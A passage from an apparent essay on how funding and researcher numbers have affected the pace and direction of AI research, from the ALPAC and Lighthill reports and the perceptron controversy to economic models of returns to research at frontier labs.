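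Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million, or about $2,700 per chip. He estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from another part of Google for AlphaGo alone. At $2,700 per chip, Goertzel's $3 million would have bought about 1,100 chips, with nothing left for salaries or electricity. A chip of that time performed roughly ten trillion operations a second. Training a language model with 100 billion parameters requires about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have taken all 1,100 chips about 17 years. On the chips of 2009 it would have taken far longer. Goertzel's budget therefore could not have bought the kind of general system that exists today. The calculation doesn't apply to his own design, because he was not planning to train a language model.

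Voss and Jovanović reply that hardware may not be a major bottleneck, since ChatGPT works so well. But ChatGPT's success in 2023 doesn't show what was possible in 2009. Goertzel replies that the world could also have had better hardware sooner if people had really tried to improve chips in 1995. He is probably right, but speeding up the whole chip industry would have cost vastly more than $3 million a year.

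Goertzel also thinks events have roughly followed a 2005 forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who used the growth of computing power to predict human-level AI by 2029. If so, the date depended mainly on computing power, and extra money for AGI designs in 2009 would have changed it only a little. Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known how hard people would try. Goertzel answered that Kurzweil's growth curves already reflected people's habit of withholding money from a technology until it has been shown to work.

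The small projects' results help explain that habit. Goertzel told MIRI in 2013 that AGI research had had only modest successes, not yet a dramatic one. Voss and Jovanović concede that no cognitive architecture has shown enough commercial promise to attract much funding. They partly blame the systems, which they consider too modular, too inefficient and short of a deep theory of learning. In 2017, by contrast, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 improved with every extra day of training and with more computers. An investor could expect more money to produce a better program, while a small AGI project with no such trend could promise only more programmers.

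A lack of results can't fully explain who got funded, though. Thiel backed DeepMind before it had trained anything, and OpenAI had $1 billion in pledges when it was announced. Goertzel spoke at the Singularity Summit, the conference that led Legg and Hassabis to Thiel. So he could reach some wealthy people who took AGI seriously, but he still did not get the $3 million a year he sought. It is unclear whether they judged his design correctly.

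### What an unfunded design can tell us

Proponents of cognitive architectures answer that nobody ever tried their designs at scale. This is true, and the history of neural networks is a good reason to take it seriously. Researchers explored neural networks for decades before large data sets and fast chips made them work. In 1995 a sceptic could have said that neural networks had produced no result worth scaling up, as sceptics now say about cognitive architectures.

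But the builders of any unfunded design can give the same answer, including those whose designs are hopeless. Suppose that somebody gives a design a 10% chance of being sound. If it gets no money, it will fail to produce AGI whether it is sound or not, so the failure is uninformative and the chance should stay at 10%. Now suppose that it gets a reasonable budget, with which a sound design would succeed half the time and an unsound one never. If it fails, the chance that it was sound becomes

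(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5%.

The adjustment for SingularityNET's $36 million should be smaller than this, because an unknown part of the money went to the marketplace. Language models received vastly more money than any cognitive architecture, so their greater success is only weak evidence about what the architectures would have done with the same amount.

The cost forecasts are easier to judge. Goertzel wanted $30 million in 2009. Altman and Brockman planned on $100 million in 2015, but little more than a year later they were considering billions a year. At that point, Sutskever had reason to believe that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough in total. OpenAI spent more than $15 billion on compute in 2025 alone, and people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Even the people whose approach worked had badly underestimated its cost. So even if Goertzel or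 Voss has a sound design, there is reason to doubt that a few million dollars a year would have been enough to finish it.

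## What happened to AI research when governments cut or raised its funding?

Governments mostly cut AI funding in fields that had already stopped making progress, and disappointing results prompted many of the cuts. Increases in funding mostly produced more of whatever research was fashionable. But some funding changes had outside causes, such as the Vietnam War or fear of Japan, and these come closest to natural experiments.

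### Machine translation after 1966

In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed the press a computer that translated a few dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences into English. For the next ten years the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for research on machine translation. In 1964, worried about the lack of progress, they had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories.

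ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) considers two reasons for funding machine translation research: it might be intellectually important, or it might soon save money or meet a practical need. The committee judged that most of the money had been given for the practical reason, so it studied the market for translation. The government had no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work in Washington, and no agency there had asked the employment service for a full-time translator. The Air Force's machine translation system took 109 days to deliver a document, compared with 65 for outside contractors, mostly because people had to prepare and correct the output.

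Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that the translations were poor and the scepticism justified, but objects to one comparison. ALPAC remarked that the sentences from the 1954 demonstration read better than the output of later general systems, two of them still prototypes, but the 1954 program had been built to handle those sentences and little else.

ALPAC put the government's spending at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate, because the larger figure includes conferences, linguistics work that had little to do with translation, and Air Force grants spent mostly on computer equipment.

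In a statement attached to the ALPAC report, Pierce asked for $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centers. This was more than the government had been spending each year on machine translation, even by ALPAC's figure. He argued that the work had to be fairly large because experiments with miniature models of language had proved deceptive. The letter introducing his statement mentions a fear that officials who read the report alone would stop funding computational linguistics too. ALPAC had therefore recommended a change of direction, but its report effectively ended most funding for machine translation research for a decade, according to *Machine Translation*, Hutchins's short history of the field.

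The cut was less sudden than people often think. Before it, projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown's had received no funding after 1963. Others continued for years afterward. Wayne State University's project lasted until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975, and the German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978. Researchers in Europe and Japan kept making progress. Hutchins blames ALPAC for damaging American work on languages other than English, because the committee had considered only what American officials and scientists needed to read.

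Steady funding probably would not have produced good machine translation by, say, 1976. Hutchins (1995) notes in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* that the first researchers had too little computer memory, no high-level programming languages and hardly any help from linguists. The statistical method that eventually displaced hand-written rules needed huge collections of text and a great deal of computing. In 1984, IBM's statistical system for transcribing speech still kept a mainframe busy overnight for each sentence. ALPAC probably delayed useful but mediocre translation systems in the United States by some years, but it is much less likely to have delayed good ones.

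### Britain after the Lighthill report

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded British university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1972) describes the review as a lay person's impressions after two months of reading. Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, such as programs that read printed characters, and of computer models of the brain and of psychology. He thought the third part, the attempt to connect the other two by building general-purpose robots, had failed. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program has to search multiplies with every step, so a method that solves a toy problem may be useless on a real one.

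The council commissioned the review partly to deal with quarrels dividing the AI professors at the University of Edinburgh, one of the largest British centers for the field. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls quite a strong one. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticism to his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. The British cut therefore had causes besides the state of the research, which makes it a slightly better test of the effects of funding than ALPAC.

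Accounts of what followed differ. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019), who had arrived in Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, remembers a drastic reduction in funding in Britain and across the world. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, describes a loss of confidence among British academics that lasted a decade. Yet Edinburgh kept an AI department, which the university reorganized in 1974. Archives of IT, which interviews people from the history of British computing, records that Bundy received the new department's first lectureship and was relieved that the quarrels had stopped.

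Bundy's claim about the rest of the world is doubtful, because American funders began tightening their terms before Lighthill's report. Growth in US science funding slowed from about 1965. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military use. Until then, DARPA, by far the largest American funder of AI, had given a few leading researchers millions of dollars and let them spend it much as they liked. Lighthill's report gave sceptics at DARPA another argument, and American robotics funding did fall in the 1970s, but the policy was already in place.

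The American field did not shrink during the first "AI winter". According to the historian Thomas Haigh, the main AI interest group of the ACM, the American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978, the years when the winter was supposedly at its worst. Membership costs little and does not measure salaries, but the cuts fell mainly on a few large laboratories, and people elsewhere kept joining. The AI winters are also barely visible in long-run counts of the field's output.

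Lighthill's preferences affected the direction of British research more clearly than its size. He wanted general robotics stopped but approved of computer models of the nervous system, which few American AI researchers supported at the time. Geoffrey Hinton, later the best-known champion of neural networks, was a doctoral student at Edinburgh in those years. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had worked on such models before the report, so Lighthill does not deserve credit for deep learning. But his report did not threaten this research as it did robotics.

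### Why neural network research collapsed in the 1960s

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used money from the US Office of Naval Research to build the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to tell simple images apart. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the perceptron's limits. According to the popular account, the book halted neural network research for fifteen years by scaring off its funders.

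The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. Its best-known limit is that, given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, no choice of weights and threshold makes it switch on when exactly one input is 1 and stay off otherwise. To do this, it must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must also switch on when either input alone is 1, so both weights must be greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*, so the perceptron also switches on when both inputs are 1.

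An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem by detecting when both inputs are 1 and suppressing the output. Researchers knew this by 1961, but they didn't have a way to train such a network. When the output was wrong, they had no reliable rule for deciding which weights in the earlier layers were responsible.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with many of the people involved. It gives strong evidence against the popular story that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) ended early neural network research, because two of the three main American groups had given up several years before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University stopped in about 1965. Widrow told Olazaran that they had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with several layers and never succeeded. The group at the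 Stanford Research Institute stopped at about the same time, as its money ran out. Rosenblatt himself had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962, which included training the earlier layers.

Olazaran's evidence suggests that money mattered more than Minsky and Papert's book. For ten years from 1964, DARPA provided about three quarters of American AI funding and concentrated it on a few centers of symbolic AI, which also had the computers. A naval grant was typically $40,000 to $50,000, while DARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Minsky and Papert admitted that competition for funding was one of their motives, since they thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. Symbolic AI and neural network research had not always had different funders. Minsky's early work at MIT also drew on money from the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research, according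 to a history column in Communications of the ACM.

Funding can change a research group's direction without changing its members, as it did at the Stanford Research Institute. When its neural network project ended, the group spent a few months choosing a new subject and up to two years persuading DARPA to pay for it. The result was Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions with symbolic methods. The group had to hire a former student of Minsky's to teach them LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI. DARPA then supported them for six or seven years.

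The two naval officials who knew Rosenblatt's work best were unsure whether he would have succeeded with DARPA's money. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the day. Marvin Denicoff confirmed that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared, but warned against concluding that money would have made the difference. In his experience, a program made 80 or 90% of its progress in the first few years, and he had heard many researchers plead for "just one more million dollars". Both men had turned down, or failed to support, the larger project, so they had some motive to think it hopeless, but their views are consistent with what Widrow said about his own failure.

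*Perceptrons* made the retreat from neural networks look final. Papert (1988) conceded that the book had proved much less than people read into it, because its serious results concerned networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Olazaran (1996) returned to this point in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, arguing that the official reading prevailed because symbolic AI was establishing itself at the time, with its own authorities and its own way of distributing resources. *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, instead attributes the history almost entirely to technique, arguing that neural networks declined because researchers could not scale them up and revived in the 1980s when they could.

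The technical explanation better accounts for why people left. Widrow had a permanent post and a successful method, but he still left to work on adaptive filters that later cleaned up telephone lines. Money and reputation better explain why so few people came back. In 1974 Paul Werbos described backpropagation, the missing training procedure, in his doctoral thesis at Harvard, but hardly anybody in AI noticed. It became widely known only in 1986, through a paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams. A larger community would probably have picked the idea up sooner, but large neural networks would still have had to wait for faster computers. The funders' choice therefore delayed small networks by perhaps ten years, and large ones by rather less.

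### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $850 million plan to build computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason. Researchers hoped to do this by expressing knowledge as statements in logic and building machines with many processors that drew conclusions from those statements in parallel.

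The project ended in 1992 after spending about half the announced sum. Its engineers had built working parallel machines and the software to run them. The government gave the software away, but few people outside the project wanted it. Ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that special machines for logic had lost their advantage. Faster logic machines also didn't help with the main difficulty, which was getting knowledge into the computer. The project trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists but had almost no effect on the arrival of general AI.

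Japan's Fifth Generation project had a larger effect abroad. Britain, whose AI researchers had been short of money since the Lighthill report, launched the £350 million Alvey program in 1983. In the same year, DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas. These increases are the best natural experiment among the funding changes discussed here, because their immediate cause was the project's announcement in Tokyo in 1981 rather than a sudden improvement in AI.

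DARPA wanted three military systems from its Strategic Computing Initiative: a truck that drove itself across country, an assistant for fighter pilots and a program to help manage battles. It expected work on these to lead to better chips, vision and reasoning. By 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions, half of them in industry. Neither the truck nor the pilot's assistant went into service. A planning program called DART did, and it scheduled the transport of troops and supplies for the Gulf War so well that its supporters credited it with repaying everything DARPA had spent on AI. If they were right, the initiative was a good investment for the Pentagon, but it was still disappointing as a route to machine intelligence because DART could solve only one kind of problem.

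Most of the new money, public and private, went into expert systems. One of them, which configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment, saved the company an estimated $40 million in six years. By 1985 companies were spending over $1 billion a year on AI. The surge in funding sped up research in the sense that many more people built many more systems, but they relied on a single approach. The systems were expensive to maintain, failed badly on unusual cases and could not learn.

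### The fall after 1987

In 1987, general-purpose workstations became good enough to replace LISP machines, costly computers designed for AI programs, and a half-billion-dollar industry vanished in about a year. Also in 1987, Jack Schwartz took over the DARPA office that ran Strategic Computing. He dismissed expert systems as clever programming and cut the AI budget deeply. DARPA later turned to research it could score on benchmarks.

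Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the consequences. Start-ups could no longer find investors. Grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers most. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. But he found no evidence that established professors left AI in large numbers or that universities dropped their AI courses. A permanent post lets a professor outlast a funding cut that would push a student who needs a stipend into another subject.

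The field also became more varied. Two general conferences had dominated AI in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers had spread over about a dozen. Brooks built robots that reacted to their surroundings without first constructing a model of the world. Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which represent uncertain beliefs and update them as evidence arrives. Others bred programs by a process modelled on evolution. Research on neural networks also revived, mostly outside MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which had received much of DARPA's money.

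The funding cuts may not have caused the variety of new approaches. Haigh attributes it to a loss of faith in the approaches that had dominated, which also caused the cuts. Several of the new ideas also predated the winter. Backpropagation became famous in 1986, Pearl began his work on Bayesian networks in the mid-1980s, and IBM's statistical research on speech dates from the 1970s. IBM paid for that research in the hope of selling mainframes, and its staff did not call it AI. It seems safe to conclude only that people were no longer rewarded for building expert systems once the boom ended, and that other approaches already existed for them to turn to.

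### Two long projects with a fixed plan

Cyc, an attempt to write out human common sense in formal logic, is a clear exception to the complaint, often made by defenders of neglected approaches, that funders give up too early. Lenat started it in 1984 at the Texas consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan, and continued it from the mid-1990s in his own company, with government and commercial contracts. He planned to enter knowledge by hand until the system had enough to learn the rest by reading.

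Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. Three decades and more than 1,000 person-years later, it held about 25 million rules and other statements, and people were still entering them. Cyc found some paying customers, including in medicine, but it never became able to teach itself. Its supporters can fairly reply that outsiders had too little access to the full system to test it properly. Even so, the approach had a generous trial, with a hundred times as many statements as Lenat first planned. Cyc lacked a good way to learn, and extra money paid people to enter more statements by hand.

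In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project as one of two flagship science projects, each with up to €1 billion over a decade. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led it at first, had said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. The project ended up costing about €600 million, roughly two thirds of it from the EU.

In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter complaining that the Human Brain Project was too narrow, that its managers had pushed out research on how people think and perceive, and that it was likely to fail. A mediator largely agreed, the project's leader, Henry Markram, lost control, and the project became a wider program to build shared tools. When it ended in 2023, it left detailed maps of the brain, computer chips that imitate neurons, and an online research platform called EBRAINS, but no simulated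 human brain. Biologists still do not know enough about how neurons are connected and how those connections change to build one, and a bigger computer would not have supplied that knowledge. The project changed the direction of European neuroscience considerably, first toward simulation and then, after the protest, toward infrastructure.

### A small grant in Canada

The most popular example of good funding is a much smaller program run by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which pays groups of scientists at different universities to meet and work on a common question for years. CIFAR had helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004, when neural networks were again out of fashion, it gave him a program to lead, called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio joined him. The program's budget was reportedly under half a million dollars a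 year, so it cost at most about $4 million by 2012, slightly more than Goertzel had hoped for each year.

CIFAR's money paid for regular workshops and some of the members' research time, not for large computers. It also gave students a place to present work that the main conferences often rejected. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train networks with many layers, one layer at a time, which persuaded other researchers to try such networks again. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio wrote in 2015 that the group CIFAR had brought together had revived interest in deep networks. In 2012 a network that Hinton built with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a contest to recognize objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

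That network relied on plain backpropagation (not the layer-by-layer method of 2006), over a million labelled photographs that another group had collected, and two graphics chips sold for video games. CIFAR paid for none of the three, but it kept a few people working in the subject, and in touch with each other, until the chips and the data arrived. Goertzel wanted funding for a different purpose, to finish a design.

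One objection to the CIFAR story is that people tell it because deep learning succeeded. Dozens of foundations have paid small groups to meet and pursue unfashionable ideas, and nobody writes histories of the groups that failed. Much of the testimony about CIFAR also comes from people who have an interest in the story because CIFAR helped their careers. Garvey (2018) observes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that AI insiders have written most of the histories of AI.

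To illustrate the objection, suppose that funders make 200 such grants of $4 million each, and that each has a 1% chance of transforming a field. Two will probably succeed, and those are the two everybody will hear about. Each success then costs $400 million rather than $4 million, which is about what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation. That may still be a bargain, given how valuable deep learning turned out to be, but nobody knows whether the real chance was 1% or 0.1%. To find out, someone would have to list every grant of this kind made in, say, 2004 and check what became of each.

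It is also unclear how much would have changed without CIFAR. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano developed neural networks during the same years with other funding, LeCun and Bengio had university posts, and graphics chips were getting faster anyway. Somebody would probably have trained a large network on photographs by about 2015. If CIFAR made this happen a few years sooner, that would still be an excellent result for $4 million.

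### When money changed pace, direction or neither

Government funding has most clearly affected the direction of AI research. DARPA's focus on symbolic AI in the 1960s sent a group of neural network researchers into robotics, and funding in the 1980s drew companies and students into expert systems. Lighthill's report turned British funders against general robots, and the Human Brain Project shifted the direction of European neuroscientists' work more than once. In each case a few officials or advisers made the decisions, which were often wrong, or right for reasons they did not foresee.

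Effects on pace are smaller and less certain. Comparable work went ahead in Europe and Japan, so the ALPAC report probably slowed practical machine translation in the United States. The funding surge of the 1980s sped up expert systems, and CIFAR's funding may have brought deep learning forward by a few years. In all three cases, people already knew how to use the methods or were close to knowing.

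Even very large sums achieved little when researchers lacked a necessary method or machine, as with the Fifth Generation, Cyc and the attempt to simulate a brain. A giant perceptron in 1965 would probably have achieved little too. But whether a method exists depends partly on earlier funding. Almost nobody read Werbos's thesis for a decade because so few people were still looking for the method it contained. Funding ten more people to work out how to train a bigger perceptron might have been useful, even though building one would have been a waste.

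## How much faster does AI research go with more researchers?

Doubling the number of AI researchers would probably make research less than twice as fast, but the data are too poor to show how much less. Economists use a simple equation for such questions. Its solution shows why extra people matter more in some fields than in others, but the right numbers to put into it are hard to find.

### A simple model of research

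One measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find a way to reach the same level of ability with less compute. If a language model of a given quality took a month to train on 100 chips last year and takes a month on 50 of the same chips this year, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Call it A, and let L be the number of researchers. The economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for technology in general in 1995, and economists now apply it to AI:

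dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which A rises, and c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If some of them repeat one another's experiments, λ is less than 1, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size takes the same time to double A each time. If β is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an example of ideas getting harder to find in AI. Labs made an easy gain by removing duplicated text from the web pages they train on, but they can only do that once.

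Suppose that a team of constant size wants to raise A from A₀ to A₁. Moving every A to one side of the equation gives

A^(β−1) dA = c × L^λ dt

and adding up both sides over the T years that the work takes gives

(A₁^β − A₀^β) ÷ β = c × L^λ × T.

The left side does not depend on the size of the team, so T is proportional to L^(−λ). With twice as many researchers, a ten-year project would therefore take 5 years if λ is 1, 5.9 years if it is 0.75 and 7.1 years if it is 0.5. β affects how long the project takes, but not the fraction of time saved by adding researchers.

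In this model, the percentage of time saved depends only on the proportional increase in researchers, so funders can speed up a small field with fewer hires. Doubling the 40 or so researchers at Goertzel's 2006 workshop would have taken about 40 hires, while doubling the research staff of OpenAI and Anthropic would take at least 1,000. But the model assumes that the researchers' approach can reach the target at all, which was the weak point in the case for the small AGI projects.

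Extra people also bring progress forward less in a field that is already growing quickly. Suppose a field's staff triples every year, and a funder permanently doubles its size. The field then always has the staff it would otherwise have had 0.63 years later (ln 2 ÷ ln 3), so it can never get more than about seven and a half months ahead, whatever λ and β are. If the field grew by 5% a year instead, the same doubling could eventually put it 14 years ahead, though gaining all of that would take decades. A funder who doubled a stagnant AGI field in 2009 could therefore have brought its progress forward far more than one who doubles a frontier lab today, provided the field had a workable approach.

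### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in a range of industries, products and firms. In all of them, effort had risen substantially while research productivity, the growth per researcher, had fallen sharply. For example, maintaining Moore's Law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

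That sounds alarming, but chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. A ratio called the return to research makes it easier to compare such cases. For A to keep growing at a steady percentage rate, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which means that

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A.

The return to research is λ ÷ β, which on a steady path equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. It is about 5 for chips but only about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole, because US productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but extra researchers produced far more progress in chips.

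### Why the exponents are hard to measure

The figures for the US economy come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' data and found only weak evidence that the number of researchers had affected productivity at all. Both series rise so steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data are about as useful for estimating λ and β separately as three years of uncorrelated data would be. Even a λ of zero, which would mean that researchers make no difference, fits the data tolerably well (p = 0.13). It would be wrong to conclude that research is useless, but anyone who thinks that more researchers made the US economy more productive needs other reasons to think so.

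Erdil and colleagues were more successful with Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted improvements in its playing strength into efficiency gains and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. This number varied enough for them to separate the two exponents. They estimated λ at about 0.39 and β at about 0.48, for a return of about 0.83. If the same λ applied to researchers, doubling their number would cut the time for a project only to 76% of what it was. But tests need computers as well as people, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of headcount.

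Dividing one growth rate by the other would have given a return of 2.4 for Stockfish, nearly three times as high. This shortcut is reliable only when growth is steady, which it was not for Stockfish.

Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run rate of improvement for each of four other kinds of software. They counted everyone who had written a paper on a subject as one of its researchers. They then started from a very wide range of possible values and used the single data point to narrow it.

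| Field | Measure of effort | Return to research | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning and optimization) | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

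The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. The intervals for λ alone are wider. For computer vision, the interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6, so doubling the number of researchers could save anywhere from a fifth of the time to nearly all of it.

Longer records would help only partly, because it is unclear what to count. A study of chess programs could count the people working on the best ones, or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count can grow far faster because it starts from a lower base. Both counts leave out better computers and ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. Efficiency is also hard to measure, since one improvement may save much more compute in a large system than in a small one. Success also attracts more researchers, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to remove this effect from the Stockfish data.

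### Fifty years of AI research in one formula

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, avoid some of these problems by taking their exponents from outside AI. They treat AI research as an industry that uses people and computers to produce results:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is a measure of the field's output, K is the computing power available and L is the number of people. A now stands for general productivity, which covers everything else that affects output. The exponent α is the elasticity of output with respect to compute, or the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1%. The elasticity for people is 1 − α, so doubling both inputs exactly doubles output. This rules out any overall loss from duplicated work.

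Economic theory offers a way to estimate α without looking at AI's history. If companies choose the most profitable mix of people and machines, and markets are competitive, each input's share of income equals its elasticity. In the US industry accounts for 2017, pay made up about 80% of the value added in scientific research and development, so Douglas and Verstyuk set α at 0.20. The same method would give about 0.45 for the whole US economy.

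They measured L by the number of people employed in the United States as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. For K, they divided yearly US investment in computers by the price of computing power, accumulated the results and subtracted depreciation. They compared the formula with six measures of output:

- AI papers published each year
- AI patents published each year
- the ratings of the best chess programs
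- scores on a standard test of language modelling
- scores on a standard test of image recognition
- an index of their own, which draws on 8,858 combinations of a task and a data set.

For each measure they fitted only one number, the average level of productivity. The formula accounts for 93% of the variation in patents and 88% in papers. It accounts for less in chess (79%), their index (73%), language modelling (71%) and image recognition (66%).

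With α at 0.20, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, while doubling compute multiplies it by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Compute has doubled roughly every two years, so over a decade it doubles five times and multiplies output by 2^(5 × 0.2), or 2. This matches the growth in AI papers and patents, whose numbers double about every ten years. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that cheaper computing has been the main driver of progress but that researchers have received too little credit.

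However, the ten-year calculation assumes that the number of researchers did not grow. If it had also doubled over the decade, the formula would predict about 3.5 times the output. The figure of 1.74 comes from how one American industry divided its income in 2017, not from observing what happened when laboratories hired more people. The good fit is some reassurance, but papers, people and computers all increased over the period, so other exponents might have fitted well too.

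Douglas and Verstyuk remark that the AI winters, which they date to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, do not look like outliers, but their data could hardly have shown a winter. They have only one observation per decade before 2000, and their inputs cover all of American computing, which kept expanding while AI budgets fell. Haigh's membership figures for the first winter also suggest that it was not an outlier.

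Papers and patents are also doubtful measures of progress, because a field can publish twice as much without building better machines. Performance measures differ from the publication counts. Douglas and Verstyuk's index doubles every two and a half to three years. They suspect that part of the gap comes from their assumption that AI always used the same share of all computing power. NVIDIA, whose chips most AI researchers use, had revenue equal to 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI's share of computing power rose similarly, the supply available to AI grew much faster than they assumed.

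### The return to research at frontier labs

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply Jones's equation to today's AI companies. They replace the number of researchers with research effort, which combines researchers, experimental compute (used for trying out ideas) and the compute that runs AI assistants. The growth rate of research effort is the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by how much the companies spend on each.

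The effect of hiring depends heavily on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If they also make up a third of research spending, doubling only the number of researchers would multiply research effort by just 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. This calculation doesn't settle whether labs could get around that limit by replacing compute with people.

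Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples every year. Staff numbers at frontier labs have grown almost that fast, and the world's supply of AI chips grows by about 3.3 times a year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, and the labs are on a steady path, the return to research is

ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

The logarithms convert yearly multiples into growth rates. If efficiency instead grows tenfold every year, the return is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1. A permanent doubling of research effort eventually makes efficiency twice as high as it would otherwise have been if the return is 1, and more than four times as high if the return is 2.1. The return also helps determine whether AI systems that do research could keep speeding up progress without more people or chips.

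Whether efficiency grows threefold or tenfold a year depends partly on which improvements are counted. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds an informal estimate from Anthropic that later improvements, such as better prompting and the use of tools, contribute another factor of three a year, for a combined factor of nine.

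Other estimates use different evidence. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked backwards from the growing length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale and tracked those with the best algorithms at each date. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of ability, even if a more expensive model reached it earlier. The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and he admits that it might change from day to day.

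Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the inventions directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 study implied that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of those years, added estimates for others from the literature, and could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest appears only in large models. According to the paper, replacing an older network design with the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain at 2023 compute levels, on a logarithmic scale.

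| Estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency | Return if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| 2024 study of pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times (2 to 37) | 1.1 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 9 times (3 to 40) | 2.0 |
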